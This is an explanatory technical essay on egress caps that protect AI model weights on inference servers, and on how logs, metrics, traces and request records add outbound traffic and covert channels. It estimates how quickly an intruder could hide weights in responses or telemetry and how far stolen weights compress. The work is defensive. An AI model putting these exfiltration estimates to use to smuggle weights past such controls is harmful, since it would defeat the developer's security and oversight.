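# Logs, metrics and traces under output caps on AI inference servers

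## Why output caps protect model weights, and why telemetry strains them

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. To serve the public, a developer loads the weights onto many computers in a data center. These serving hosts receive a user's text (the prompt) and generate a reply (the response), so the weights have to be stored in usable form on machines that constantly exchange data with the outside world.

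An intruder who takes over a serving host can read the weights but must still move a copy out. An egress cap slows the transfer by enforcing a limit on how many bytes can leave the protected network in a given time. Responses are far smaller than the weights, so a cap can leave room for responses while making a theft take days or months.

Serving hosts send out telemetry as well as responses. Telemetry is data about the hosts' own operation, and it consists of logs (time-stamped records of single events), metrics (numbers measured repeatedly, such as queue length or chip temperature), traces (the timed steps of one request) and request records (stored copies of prompts and responses). Engineers use it to keep the service running, and security teams use it to find intruders. There can be more telemetry than response data, and an intruder who controls a host also controls what that host writes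 into its logs.

### Size as a defense

Model weights take up far more space than most data worth stealing, such as a mailbox or a company's source code, which can leave through an ordinary connection before anyone notices. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) calculate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, come to about 1.34 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits each. A 100-gigabit link, such as the one that joined the two machines in their test cluster, could carry a 1 TB file in 80 seconds. If traffic is limited to 10 megabytes per second, the same file takes 28 hours, and at 1 megabyte per second it takes eleven and a half days.

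Enforcing an output cap doesn't require judging content. A device on the cable counts bytes and blocks any beyond the limit, and encrypted or disguised weights count like any other bytes. So a cap can hold even when an intruder controls every serving host, provided the intruder can't tamper with the counting device.

Ryan Greenblatt worked this idea out in detail in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. The argument depends on how much text a model generates over its working life relative to its size. Greenblatt started from the Chinchilla scaling laws, an empirical rule for spending a training budget well. Under that rule, a model has about one weight for every twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. A developer that expected its model to generate vastly more text than it was trained on would do better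 to spend more on training. Lifetime output should therefore stay within a factor of ten or a hundred of the training text, and so within a few orders of magnitude of the model's size. Greenblatt made an exception for cheap, heavily used models, which developers deliberately keep small and run for far more tokens.

The second step is to shrink the output. Greenblatt's design has an inner data center, which holds the strong model, and an outer one, which serves users. Both hold a copy of a weaker model that the developer could tolerate losing, trained to imitate the strong one. The inner center sends only the information needed to correct the weak model's predictions, and the outer center uses those corrections to rebuild the full response. The inner center never needs to send out prompts, rejected drafts or most of a model's intermediate reasoning. Greenblatt hoped for 0.1 bits per token.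 Fabien Roger tested the idea for the essay with pairs of small research models and got below 1 bit per token, though 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures.

The difference between those two figures matters a good deal. Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens in total. That text would come to a tenth of the size of the weights at 0.1 bits per token, and to their full size at 1 bit per token.

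In the proposal, published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt disclaimed any expertise in security and gave about a 25% chance that caps could cheaply force thieves to break into the data center physically. Greenblatt gave about a 60% chance that compressing and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defense even without strong guarantees. The only remark about traffic other than generated text is that the upload cable would have to carry some, such as ssh (the standard tool for logging in to a remote machine), but that this "can be tiny in aggregate." Greenblatt gave no estimate for this traffic and did not mention logs. Yet the design also creates records that someone has to read, because the developer stores all model outputs for possible later inspection and a second AI flags some of the hidden reasoning for review.

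### Adoption at Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted an output cap in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter tier of its safety policy. The cap, announced as "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", was one of more than 100 security controls. Like Greenblatt, the company reasoned that weights are so large that limiting outbound traffic slows their theft, and that security systems can block a transfer when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Its goal was stronger protection, and it expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would have great difficulty finishing before being detected.

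In the full ASL-3 report, Anthropic called the cap "a more unique, experimental control" and a step toward airgapped networks, which have no outside connection. Building it also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. The report describes centralized logging of security events with automated analysis, which requires a steady flow of records from many machines to a central point. It lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as unfinished work, but Anthropic did not specify whether telemetry had such an exception.

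The cap has stayed in place since. Anthropic listed it first among ten notable controls in its February 2026 risk report, which described its weights as "multi-terabyte," and repeated that description in an April assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. In both documents, Anthropic limits the aim of the whole program to stopping non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. The August edition of the risk report still listed egress limits, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of it on the security blog ai.rud.is. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how firm the cap is. Its accounts of the cap also omit the rate.

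Anthropic's more recent measures both tighten isolation and expand record-keeping. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, reports that Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. It also lists more "host-level observability" among the improvements, so that staff can see unexpected behavior on a machine as it happens. In its October roadmap, Anthropic planned to deploy inference (the running of a trained model) in isolated environments in the near future, having doubted in May that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. The roadmap also sets a target of January 2027 for "eyes on everything," meaning comprehensive central records of all critical AI development work. Both kinds of measure are sensible, but when the people or programs that read the records are outside the boundary, fuller records use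 more of the outbound traffic that tighter isolation restricts.

### How long a theft takes

A short formula gives the time to exfiltrate, which is how long an intruder needs to move a full copy of the weights out:

T = (S / c) / (u₁R₁ + u₂R₂ + … + uₙRₙ)

Here S is the size of the weights in gigabytes, and c is the factor by which the intruder can compress them. Each R is the number of gigabytes one channel carries outward per day, and each u is the share of that channel in which the intruder can hide data. T is in days.

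If a single cap of K bytes per day covers every channel, the sum in the formula's denominator can't exceed K, whatever the intruder does, so the theft takes at least S / (c × K) days. If one channel is exempt, that minimum is no longer guaranteed, and the defender has to estimate u and R for that channel and rely on both estimates holding up against an adversary.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a version with one channel. Their intruder already controls the server, but the defender checks that outgoing packets have the expected format. The intruder therefore has to hide the weights inside responses to fake user accounts. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion weights (3.6 TB), 200,000 fake accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of the text usable for hidden data. Under their formula, the theft takes 6,000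 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each account also receives one image a day, it takes 118 days without compression and just under 4 with it.

The paper's model also assumes a fixed 0.1% chance of detection per day. An intruder who needs 6,000 days then succeeds about a quarter of one percent of the time, and one who needs 188 days succeeds 83% of the time. Compression helps the intruder by shortening the period in which they can be detected. The model leaves out telemetry and assumes that every hidden bit travels inside a response, so it overestimates these times for any deployment where logs also get out.

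Developers already shrink weights up to about fourfold with little loss, but they need a model that still runs fast. A thief can compress the weights further because the file doesn't have to be usable until it is repaired after the transfer. Brown and colleagues split each layer's weights into small groups, sort similar groups into clusters, and store for each group only a pointer to its cluster's typical values. They then repeat the procedure on the remaining error, up to four times. After the transfer, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and retrains the model for a while to recover what it lost.

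Brown and colleagues put the attainable compression at 16 to 100 times, but the evidence weakens quickly toward the top of that range. The best result is for Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Stored at 1.15 bits per weight and retrained on a billion tokens, it scored 54.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 56.5 for the original. They call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is nearly 14-fold. At 0.58 bits per weight, about 28-fold, the score fell to 48.4, on a test where guessing earns 25. The larger Qwen2-7B lost much more, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 at roughly 1.5 bits per weight, less than 11-fold, though it got only a twentieth as much retraining.

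The most alarming figure, 160-fold compression for the 70-billion-weight Llama-3-70B, is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. Nobody ran the full evaluations on the rebuilt model. Larger models did seem easier to compress by that measure, which is a reason for caution because the models most worth stealing are larger still. Defenders should assume attackers can achieve fourfold compression, and it would be prudent to plan for 16-fold. Higher ratios for frontier models are still speculative.

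Slowing a theft of model weights gives defenders more time to respond. A fast theft ends before anyone can intervene. Without a cap, a thousand compromised hosts could steal a 1 TB model by leaking a gigabyte each, which takes less than a second on a good link. An intermediate theft lasts days or weeks, long enough for staff to notice and stop it. A slow theft takes perhaps two years, by which time newer models have overtaken the stolen one. An egress cap can turn a fast theft into an intermediate one. Turning an intermediate theft into a slow one takes monitoring and a practiced response, and monitoring depends on telemetry.

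### An example deployment

Real figures for commercial services are mostly secret, so this section uses an illustrative deployment with 1 TB of weights and 1,000 serving hosts. Each host answers 10 requests per second, each with a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token response, at 4 bytes of text per token.

The fleet then handles 864 million requests a day. At 2,000 bytes each, responses total 20 megabytes per second, or 1.73 TB per day. Incoming prompts total twenty times as much, about 35 TB per day, but a cap on outgoing data does not apply to them. Each host sends only 20 kilobytes of responses per second, whereas Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a large node of 72 processors might need about 1.4 megabytes per second.

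Greenblatt's ratio is unfavorable in this example. At two bytes each, 1 TB of weights is 500 billion numbers, and the fleet generates 432 billion tokens a day, so it takes about 28 hours to generate as many tokens as the model has weights. A cap that leaves room for plain-text responses would, on its own, allow someone to steal the whole model in less than a day.

Compressing the responses allows a lower cap, but it also raises telemetry's share of the remaining traffic. At the 1 bit per token that Roger's experiment reached, the day's responses shrink from 1.73 TB to 54 GB, and a thief would need more than 18 days to send uncompressed weights out under a cap of that size. But if every request also writes one 200-byte log line, the logs come to 173 GB a day, three times the size of the compressed responses.

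### The dispute over logs

People who work on egress limits disagree about how serious this problem is. Those who study hidden data in model outputs have tended to treat logging as solved. They argue that logs and developer logins are old channels with established defenses, and that an operator can limit both to small transfers. They consider responses harder to limit because the service exists to send them, and throttling them would break it.

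A critic of that position answered that weights are easier to steal through logs than through responses. A few trillion tokens of responses is a lot of text for a thief to collect, while a few terabytes of logs is not unusual. Someone able to run code on the serving hosts can probably also read their logs. Logs are also cheaper for the thief because the operator pays for them, whereas a thief who hides weights in responses has to receive those responses, normally as a paying customer. Even if every token carried the theoretical maximum of about 17.6 bits, which would turn the text into obvious gibberish, 1 TB would take some 450 billion tokens, or more than $11 million at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens.

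The figures in the table for the example deployment are all estimates. The 10% share for responses follows Brown and colleagues' assumption for text. The 0.5% share assumes that the developer checks responses by re-running a sample of them, which leaves an intruder much less room. The last row adds one 2,000-byte log record per request, and its 10% share is a placeholder that isn't based on any measurement.

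| What the intruder can use | Hidden data per day | Time for 1 TB, uncompressed | Time with 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every byte of the responses | 1,728 GB | 14 hours | 52 minutes |
| 10% of the responses | 173 GB | 5.8 days | 8.7 hours |
| 0.5% of the responses | 8.6 GB | 116 days | 7.2 days |
| 0.5% of the responses and 10% of the logs | 181 GB | 5.5 days | 8.3 hours |

The top row is a worst case that would almost certainly be noticed, since every user would get noise instead of answers. It is useful because it assumes nothing about the intruder's skill or caution. The bottom two rows are the ones that matter for telemetry. Checking responses delays the theft of uncompressed weights by months and of compressed weights by a week, but a single unguarded log record per request removes nearly all of that delay.

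In response to this objection, the optimists conceded that logs are a channel worth worrying about, and that a hardened environment would have to reduce both the volume of its logs and the room for hidden data inside them. They did not know how large the minimum necessary logs would be compared with the responses.

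## What a serving host reports, and how much of it there is

A serving host can operate with very little telemetry. By default, vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, writes roughly one log line per request and keeps most other information as running totals. Operators usually collect far more by adding traces, logs from their own software, and copies of prompts and responses.

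### One request through vLLM

A request first reaches vLLM's API server, which accepts web traffic and writes a line to an access log for each request. Load balancers and monitoring tools also frequently check that the server is working, and each check adds a line. vLLM's *Logging Configuration* describes a setting that keeps these checks out of the log. Red Hat's *vLLM arguments reference* suggests turning off the whole access log in production to reduce delays.

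vLLM can also log the text of prompts, but this is off by default. Logged prompts have no maximum length unless the operator sets one, according to a copy of the settings on the documentation site Mintlify. Logging responses requires a second setting, which is also off by default.

The request then enters the engine, which schedules work on the GPUs. According to vLLM's *Metrics*, the engine records when it queues the request, starts work on it, produces tokens, and has to return a request to the queue to make room for others. From these times vLLM calculates how long the request waited, how long the prompt took to process, and the gaps between tokens. It adds each result to a histogram, which counts how many results fall into each range of values. Every five seconds it writes one log line with the queue lengths, cache use and token throughput.

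Besides histograms, vLLM has counters, which only go up, such as total tokens generated, and gauges, which go up and down, such as the number of requests running. vLLM's *Production Metrics* lists about 50 metrics, more than 20 of them histograms. Each range in a histogram is a separate series of numbers, so one vLLM process probably produces between 500 and 1,000 series.

A separate program, NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, runs on each machine with GPUs and publishes hardware readings such as temperature, power draw and memory use. NVIDIA's *Install DCGM Exporter* gives a default of one reading every 30 seconds.

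If the operator turns on tracing, vLLM also sends spans in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for a call to a language model, including the model's name, settings such as temperature, the number of input and output tokens, the reason the response ended, and identifiers for the response and the conversation. These fields may change because the conventions still have "Development" status. The conventions describe the call from the caller's side, so a gateway could write this span instead of the serving host.

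By default, OpenTelemetry leaves prompts and responses out of spans because the text is sensitive and often large. Developers can opt in to including it, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as testing before release. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference to it on the span.

That separately stored text is a request record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an optional event for it that contains the full chat history and the request's settings. Operators often keep traces for only a small share of requests, but OpenTelemetry recommends that any code that uploads the full text run even for requests whose traces are dropped. An operator who cuts traces to 1% of requests could still be sending out a full copy of every prompt and response.

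### From the host to storage

Code inside the serving software creates the records, and a small program on the same machine, called the agent, gathers them by reading log files or receiving spans over a local connection. The agent passes the records to a collector, which filters, reformats and batches them before sending them to a database. A queue may hold the records if the database can't keep up. Engineers search the database when something goes wrong.

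Real pipelines often merge or skip some of these steps. At OpenAI, an agent on each machine labels every log line, applies sampling rules and reformats the line before a router directs it to storage, according to *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50% and Freed 30,000 Cores*, a case study from the open-source software foundation CNCF. OpenAI uses the ClickHouse database for logs, and the database's maker described a cluster with 90 parts, each stored in two copies (ClickHouse, 2025). At the chatbot company Character.AI, agents do all the filtering on each machine and write straight to the database, according to ClickHouse's *Scaling observability at Character.AI* (2025). Anthropic uses similar components, including the log collector Vector, OpenTelemetry and ClickHouse, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes on its software.

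In both the OpenAI and Character.AI pipelines, the agent on the host filters out some log lines. This reduces the traffic from a healthy host, but an intruder who controls the host also controls the filtering.

Hosts usually push logs and spans, which means the host opens the connection and controls when and how much it sends. Metrics are more often scraped, which means a monitoring system such as the open-source Prometheus connects to each host at regular intervals and fetches the current values. vLLM's documentation mentions intervals of 15 to 60 seconds, with one second as another possibility.

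Scraping lets the collector control the timing, but the host still writes the reply, which crosses the boundary outward. A firewall that only stops hosts from opening outbound connections would let the reply through. An egress cap has to count the reply's bytes like any others.

The two methods also lose data differently. If Prometheus misses one scrape of a counter, the next scrape still contains the correct total, but when an agent drops a log line, nothing later in the stream replaces it.

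### Volumes in the example deployment

Four formulas give the daily volume of telemetry in the example deployment, with its 1,000 hosts and 864 million requests a day:

- Logs = requests × lines per request × bytes per line
- Traces = requests × spans per request × bytes per span
- Metrics = hosts × series per host × samples per day × bytes per sample
- Request records = requests × (bytes of prompt + bytes of response)

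All the inputs in the table are assumptions, and all the results are estimates.

| Stream | Assumption | Volume per day | Compared with responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,000 bytes per request | 1.73 TB | 1 |
| Logs | 10 lines of 300 bytes per request | 2.59 TB | 1.5 times |
| Traces | 20 spans of 500 bytes per request | 8.64 TB | 5 times |
| Metrics | 10,000 series per host, every 15 seconds, 1.5 bytes per sample | 0.086 TB | 0.05 times |
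| Request records | 40,000 bytes of prompt and 2,000 bytes of response per request | 36.3 TB | 21 times |

Logs, traces and metrics total 11.3 TB a day, between six and seven times the volume of the responses. Each host sends about 131 kilobytes of this telemetry per second, compared with 20 kilobytes of responses. Adding request records more than quadruples the telemetry total, almost entirely because they include the prompts. Prompts arrive through the gateway, so the operator could store them there instead of sending them back across the boundary.

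In these formulas, logs and traces grow with the number of requests, and metrics grow with the number of hosts, so an idle fleet produces almost as much metric data as a busy one. Response length doesn't affect logs or traces much. If responses averaged 5,000 tokens, as they might for a model that writes out lengthy reasoning, they would total 17 TB a day, more than logs, traces and metrics combined. With responses of 100 tokens, common when a software agent makes many small calls, the same telemetry would be 33 times as large as the responses.

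### How realistic the log figures are

Published figures for the size of a log line vary widely. *Scaling our Observability platform beyond 100 Petabytes* (Crispin and McDiarmid, 2025) reported that ClickHouse's internal system held 100 petabytes (PB, 1,000 terabytes each) of uncompressed logs in 500 trillion rows, or 200 bytes per row. Character.AI's main services produce about 300 trillion lines, or 450 PB, a month before filtering, which is about 1,500 bytes per line. The 300 bytes assumed in the example is near the bottom of that range. At 1,500 bytes per line, the example's logs would grow from 2.6 TB to 13 TB a day.

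Ten lines per request is a high estimate for the serving software alone. With one access-log line per request, the total falls to 0.26 TB, and the summaries vLLM logs every five seconds add only about 5 GB for the whole fleet. The other nine lines would have to come from the operator's own code, such as safety filters, billing or routing, and the operator can choose how much of that code runs on the serving hosts.

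Turning on prompt logging increases log volume much more. With no limit on length, it would add nearly 35 TB of prompt text a day.

Character.AI greatly reduces its total by filtering. It keeps every error and warning, but only one in 10,000 routine lines from its main services and one in 100 from the others, which leaves about 50 billion entries a month. If those entries still average 1,500 bytes, they come to about 2.5 TB a day from more than 4,000 servers, close to the example's total for 1,000 hosts.

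### How realistic the trace figures are

An average span size of 500 bytes is plausible. OpenTelemetry defines 24 fields for a model call that don't hold message text or tool definitions, and their names alone total about 560 characters. A span with all of them would probably take up a kilobyte before compression. A span for a simple internal step can be much smaller, since it needs only a name, two timestamps and a few identifiers.

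The number of spans is less certain. A request that passes through many services can generate 20 spans, but many of those services may run outside the boundary. If the serving host writes only two spans per request, traces fall to 0.86 TB a day, half the volume of the responses.

The measurements available from large operators cover ordinary web services. *Mint* (2024) reports that the five Alibaba services with the most trace data stored an average of 7,639 GB a day. At the storage price in the paper, keeping a month of that data costs about $115,000 a month. An older figure for Facebook, repeated in *An Online Probabilistic Distributed Tracing System* (2024), is 1.16 GB per second, or about 100 TB a day. Compared with these figures, 8.6 TB looks reasonable for a large service, but neither comes with the request count needed for a closer comparison.

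Few operators would trace every request. In a test on a small train-ticketing application, doing so raised the average response time by 16% and the slowest response times by 180%. The example's 8.6 TB is the volume with every request traced, so most operators would probably collect less.

### Metrics are only small after compression

The figure of 1.5 bytes per metric sample reflects how monitoring databases compress repeated measurements. An uncompressed sample takes 16 bytes, eight for the time and eight for the value. Facebook's Gorilla, an in-memory database for metrics, averaged 1.37 bytes per sample in 2015, when it was taking in about 12 million samples per second.

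Facebook's *Beringei*, an account of a later database built on the same work, explains the method. For timestamps, the database stores only changes in the interval between samples, so a host that reports exactly every 15 seconds needs almost no space for them. For values, it stores only the bits that differ from the previous value, so an unchanged value also takes very little space. The original numbers can be rebuilt exactly. Facebook found that this method shrank its data by at least 90%. Readings that fluctuate constantly, such as GPU power, would probably compress less well than Facebook's average.

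This compression normally happens in the database, after the data has left the host. In a scrape, vLLM sends each value as a line of text with its full name and labels, and a typical line in its documentation is about 100 bytes long. The sample GPU reading in NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter* is about as long because it includes a long identifier for the chip. At 100 bytes per sample, the example's metrics come to 5.8 TB a day, which is 67 times the figure in the table and more than three times the size of the responses. Ordinary compression of the scrape would remove much of the difference because the names repeat. But to get down to 86 GB at the boundary, the operator needs a collector inside the boundary that stores or forwards the samples in a compact form.

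Ten thousand series per host is probably high. Facebook said its systems each wrote "hundreds to thousands" of counters, and vLLM and the GPU readings together might account for one or two thousand series. But labels can raise the number quickly. NVIDIA warns that every new combination of labels creates another series, and recommends adding only the labels needed for queries and alerts.

The sampling interval matters just as much. Sampling everything once a second instead of every 15 seconds raises the compressed total from 86 GB to 1.3 TB. For performance tests, NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry* sets the exporter to one reading every 33 milliseconds, about 900 times the default rate. If each host had 200 GPU series, that setting would raise their compressed volume across the fleet from under 1 GB a day to nearly 800 GB. An operator who left it on by mistake could therefore turn the smallest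 stream into a significant one.

### Compressing logs

Log lines repeat the same phrases millions of times, so they compress far better than ordinary prose. Uber's *Reducing Logging Cost by Two Orders of Magnitude using CLP* reports 169-fold compression. One of Uber's data-processing clusters was generating up to 200 TB of logs on a busy day, and the constant writing was wearing out its disks.

CLP, the tool that Uber adapted, splits each line into its time, its fixed wording and its variable parts. It stores the time as the gap since the previous line. In the full version, it keeps one copy of each fixed phrase and each commonly repeated value in a dictionary and replaces them in the log with short references. It groups similar items into columns and compresses them with Zstandard, a general-purpose compressor.

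Uber's 169-fold compression was due more to its logs than to CLP. Uber had deployed only CLP's first stage, without the dictionaries, and this compressed the logs just 5% to 8% better than Zstandard alone, which would therefore have reached nearly 160-fold. The logs came from huge numbers of similar processing jobs, and other logs are less repetitive. In a wider comparison in *CLP*, Rodrigues, Luo and Yuan (2021) compressed logs 21-fold with Gzip, a standard compressor (to 4.72% of their original size), and 43-fold with the full version of CLP (to 2.35%). Character.AI reported 15- to 20-fold compression in its database in 2025. ClickHouse's *Compressing nginx logs 170x with column storage* reports a figure similar to Uber's, but for web access logs, where nearly every line has the same layout.

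A reasonable planning figure for a serving fleet is 20-fold compression, which would reduce the example's logs from 2.6 TB to 130 GB a day. Assuming traces compress equally well, they would fall to about 430 GB. With 86 GB of compressed metrics, the total is roughly 650 GB a day.

Responses can be compressed too, so the fair comparison is between compressed volumes. Ordinary compression shrinks English text to about a third of its size, which would leave 576 GB of responses a day, slightly less than the telemetry. Using a language model to compress the responses to 1 bit per token, as in Fabien Roger's experiment, would leave 54 GB, and the telemetry would again be 12 times as large.

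These ratios apply to ordinary log text. Encrypted data doesn't compress, so encrypted weights hidden in a log would keep their full size. Compression lets the defender set a lower cap, because the legitimate traffic needs less room.

### What large operators report

OpenAI processed more than 9 PB of logs a day in November 2025, according to CNCF. Five months earlier, ClickHouse had reported that OpenAI's log volume was growing by more than 20% a month, a rate that would multiply it by nine in a year. Anthropic's telemetry also grew sharply when use of Claude surged in 2024, according to ClickHouse (2025).

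OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, was handling about 8.64 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, not counting ChatGPT. If a tenth of those tokens were output, at 4 bytes each, the API's output text came to about 3.5 TB a day, and the company's logs were more than 2,500 times as large.

That ratio greatly exaggerates the problem for serving hosts, because the 9 PB covers the whole company, including research and training, and some systems were sending the same logs to two places. But serving hosts' logs would still exceed the API's output if they made up only 0.1% of the total, or 9 TB a day.

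Public estimates from early 2026 put a single data center's output text at 1 to 10 TB a day. The lower end starts from Google's volume of about one quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. If a tenth of those were output tokens, at 2 bytes each and spread evenly over ten data centers, each center would produce about 0.7 TB a day. The upper end assumes that the volume kept doubling every two months, as it had between May and July, and so grew 16-fold in eight months. The lower end is better supported, because two months of growth is weak evidence for the next eight. At the example deployment's 4 bytes per token, the July figure becomes about 1.3 TB a day, close to the example's 1.73 TB.

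### Which assumptions change the ranking

Each change in the table is enough by itself to reorder the streams by volume. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the figures are estimates for the example deployment before compression.

| Change | Stream | Original volume per day | New volume per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One log line per request instead of ten | Logs | 2.6 TB | 0.26 TB |
| Full prompts in the logs | Logs | 2.6 TB | 37 TB |
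| Two spans per request instead of 20 | Traces | 8.6 TB | 0.86 TB |
| Metrics sent as plain text instead of compressed | Metrics | 0.086 TB | 5.8 TB |
| Responses of 5,000 tokens instead of 500 | Responses | 1.7 TB | 17 TB |

With one log line and two spans per request and compressed metrics, the fleet sends out about 1.2 TB of this data a day, less than the volume of its uncompressed responses. With ten log lines, 20 spans and plain-text metrics, the same fleet sends 17 TB a day while serving the same model to the same users. The operator's choices account for this 14-fold difference, not counting any request records.

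### Volume during surges and failures

Average log volumes don't show the spikes on days when telemetry matters most. On March 25, 2025, OpenAI launched image generation in ChatGPT, and its log volume rose by 50% overnight. Its log database had 50% of its processing capacity free the night before and none by morning. Engineers began sampling the logs aggressively and added a third copy of the data to handle searches, but they got the problem under control only after finding an inefficient calculation in the database software.

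That surge came from new users, whose requests also produced more output. Failures can raise telemetry while output stays flat or falls. If a fifth of requests fail and users' software retries each three times, the hosts handle 60% more requests, and logs and traces grow in proportion. Failed requests also tend to produce longer records, because an error report may include a list of the program steps that led to the fault.

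Filtering rules can make the increase larger. Suppose the example fleet keeps one in 100 routine log lines, which leaves 26 GB a day. If 5% of requests then fail, and each failure writes a 3,000-byte error that the rules always keep, the errors add 130 GB a day and the log stream grows sixfold.

Mistakes in the logging pipeline can have a larger effect than faults in the service. Character.AI's engineers caused outages early on by sending records one at a time instead of in batches, and by letting unfiltered logs through. The company generates about 6,000 times as many log lines as it keeps, so even a brief lapse in filtering can overwhelm the system that receives them.

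Urgent records also tend to be sent in a less compact form. *Modernizing Logging at Uber with CLP (Part II)* (Rodrigues, Xin and Luo, 2024) describes a system that uploads a log file once the program has logged nothing for a set time, such as ten seconds, or once a maximum wait, such as five minutes, has passed. Engineers can set shorter delays for errors so that they see them sooner. During an incident, this would produce more and smaller files, which contain less repetition for the compressor to remove.

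A host can log more without sending out more data. On OpenAI's busiest machines, the logging agents ran short of processor time and dropped log lines. Metric volume is steadier because a host reports the same set of series whether its requests succeed or fail. It rises mainly when labels change, for example when crashed processes restart under new names and each begins a new set of series.

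## How much a compromised host could hide in telemetry

An intruder who controls a serving host can put false values into its telemetry while keeping every record correctly formatted. A defender usually can't tell which values are false, but can calculate the maximum amount of hidden data that valid records could carry in a given time, called the stream's covert capacity. It depends on how many records the host sends and how much the format lets each record vary.

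### The confinement problem

The idea of limiting hidden channels goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which considers a customer on a shared computer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing that data to the program's owner. Wrong results would give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak data into three groups. The program might write to storage that its owner can read, such as a temporary file. It might misuse a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services. Or it might use a covert channel, Lampson's term for one not meant for communication, for example by changing how heavily it loads the computer so that another program can detect the change.

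Telemetry most closely resembles the bill in Lampson's confinement problem, where a customer runs a program that belongs to someone else. The program's owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the customer can't block it, and the program can encode data in the amounts charged. Lampson estimated that suitably restricting the bill's format would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To remove it entirely, the customer would have to determine the bill, and the owner could refuse the job. Controlling covert channels just as strictly could take substantial resources, so Lampson suggested limiting their capacity instead for customers who could accept some leakage.

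The term "covert channel" has since widened. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the security criteria that the US Department of Defense adopted as a standard in 1985, applies it to any channel that a program can exploit to move information in violation of a system's security policy. In a storage channel, one program writes something that another reads, such as a false value in a log field. In a timing channel, one program changes its use of the machine so that another sees a change in response time. Deliberately delaying a log line before sending it also creates a timing channel.

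### Thresholds for small secrets

The Defense Department's guideline considered a channel's bandwidth high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also called for operators to be able to audit the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds.

A government guide to applying the criteria later conceded that the two lower limits were "not justified based on any specific policy." Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, argued that a limit should depend on the secret. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would need about 200 seconds to leak one satellite image from an archive of 10,000. An hour's use would expose less than 0.2% of the archive, and auditors would probably notice long before the hour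 was up, so Gligor considered the threat negligible. But a channel of 0.1 bits per second, which the guideline would barely require anyone to audit, could leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. If the key stays in use for eight hours, Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

Model weights are a more extreme case than the image archive. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, which would take about 2,500 years to send through one channel at the "high" rate of 100 bits per second. Even Gligor's channel, at 10,000 bits per second, would take about 25 years.

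But a leak rate that is negligible for one host can be far too high for a serving fleet, which has many channels at once. Gligor recommended adding up the capacities of channels that programs can use in parallel, although the official criteria didn't require it. If each of 1,000 hosts leaks 100 bits per second, the theft takes two and a half years, or 58 days with the 16-fold compression that Brown and colleagues reported for a small model. At 10,000 bits per second per host, it takes about nine days, or 14 hours with compression.

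Size doesn't protect the small secrets on the same hosts, such as encryption keys and passwords for other services. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports a similar gap in a method for checking model responses. Some attacks that leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. That rate could be too slow for stealing weights to be practical, but it would still let small secrets out. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, argued that many applications shouldn't tolerate even low-capacity channels. Useful telemetry can't meet that standard, since a single 64-bit identifier could hold the whole key in Gligor's example. Operators have to protect keys in other ways, such as by storing them elsewhere or replacing them often.

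### A bound on hidden data

The covert capacity of a telemetry stream has an upper limit:

C ≤ r × (log₂V₁ + log₂V₂ + … + log₂Vₙ) + E

C is the capacity in bits per second, and r is the number of records per second. Each V is the number of different values that the collector accepts in one field. E covers the information that the timing, order and number of the records can carry.

A field with eight accepted values can carry three bits, the base-2 logarithm of eight. If a second field has four accepted values, the record has 32 possible combinations and can carry five bits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same principle to bound what an intruder can hide in a model's responses. The bound doesn't depend on how the intruder encodes the data, so it also covers methods that nobody has thought of yet.

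The maximum amount of data a compromised host could hide in a telemetry field depends on the range of values the collector accepts, which can be much wider than the range healthy hosts send. A GPU temperature between 30 and 90 whole degrees has 61 possible values, so each reading can carry just under 6 bits. If the collector accepts any 64-bit number in that field, each reading can carry up to 64 bits. A written specification doesn't lower this limit unless it is enforced.

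Links between fields reduce how much a compromised host can hide, but only if something checks them. If a record contains the input token count, the output token count and their total, the total adds no capacity once the collector rejects records that don't add up. The output count adds none either if the gateway counts the tokens itself and compares the two numbers.

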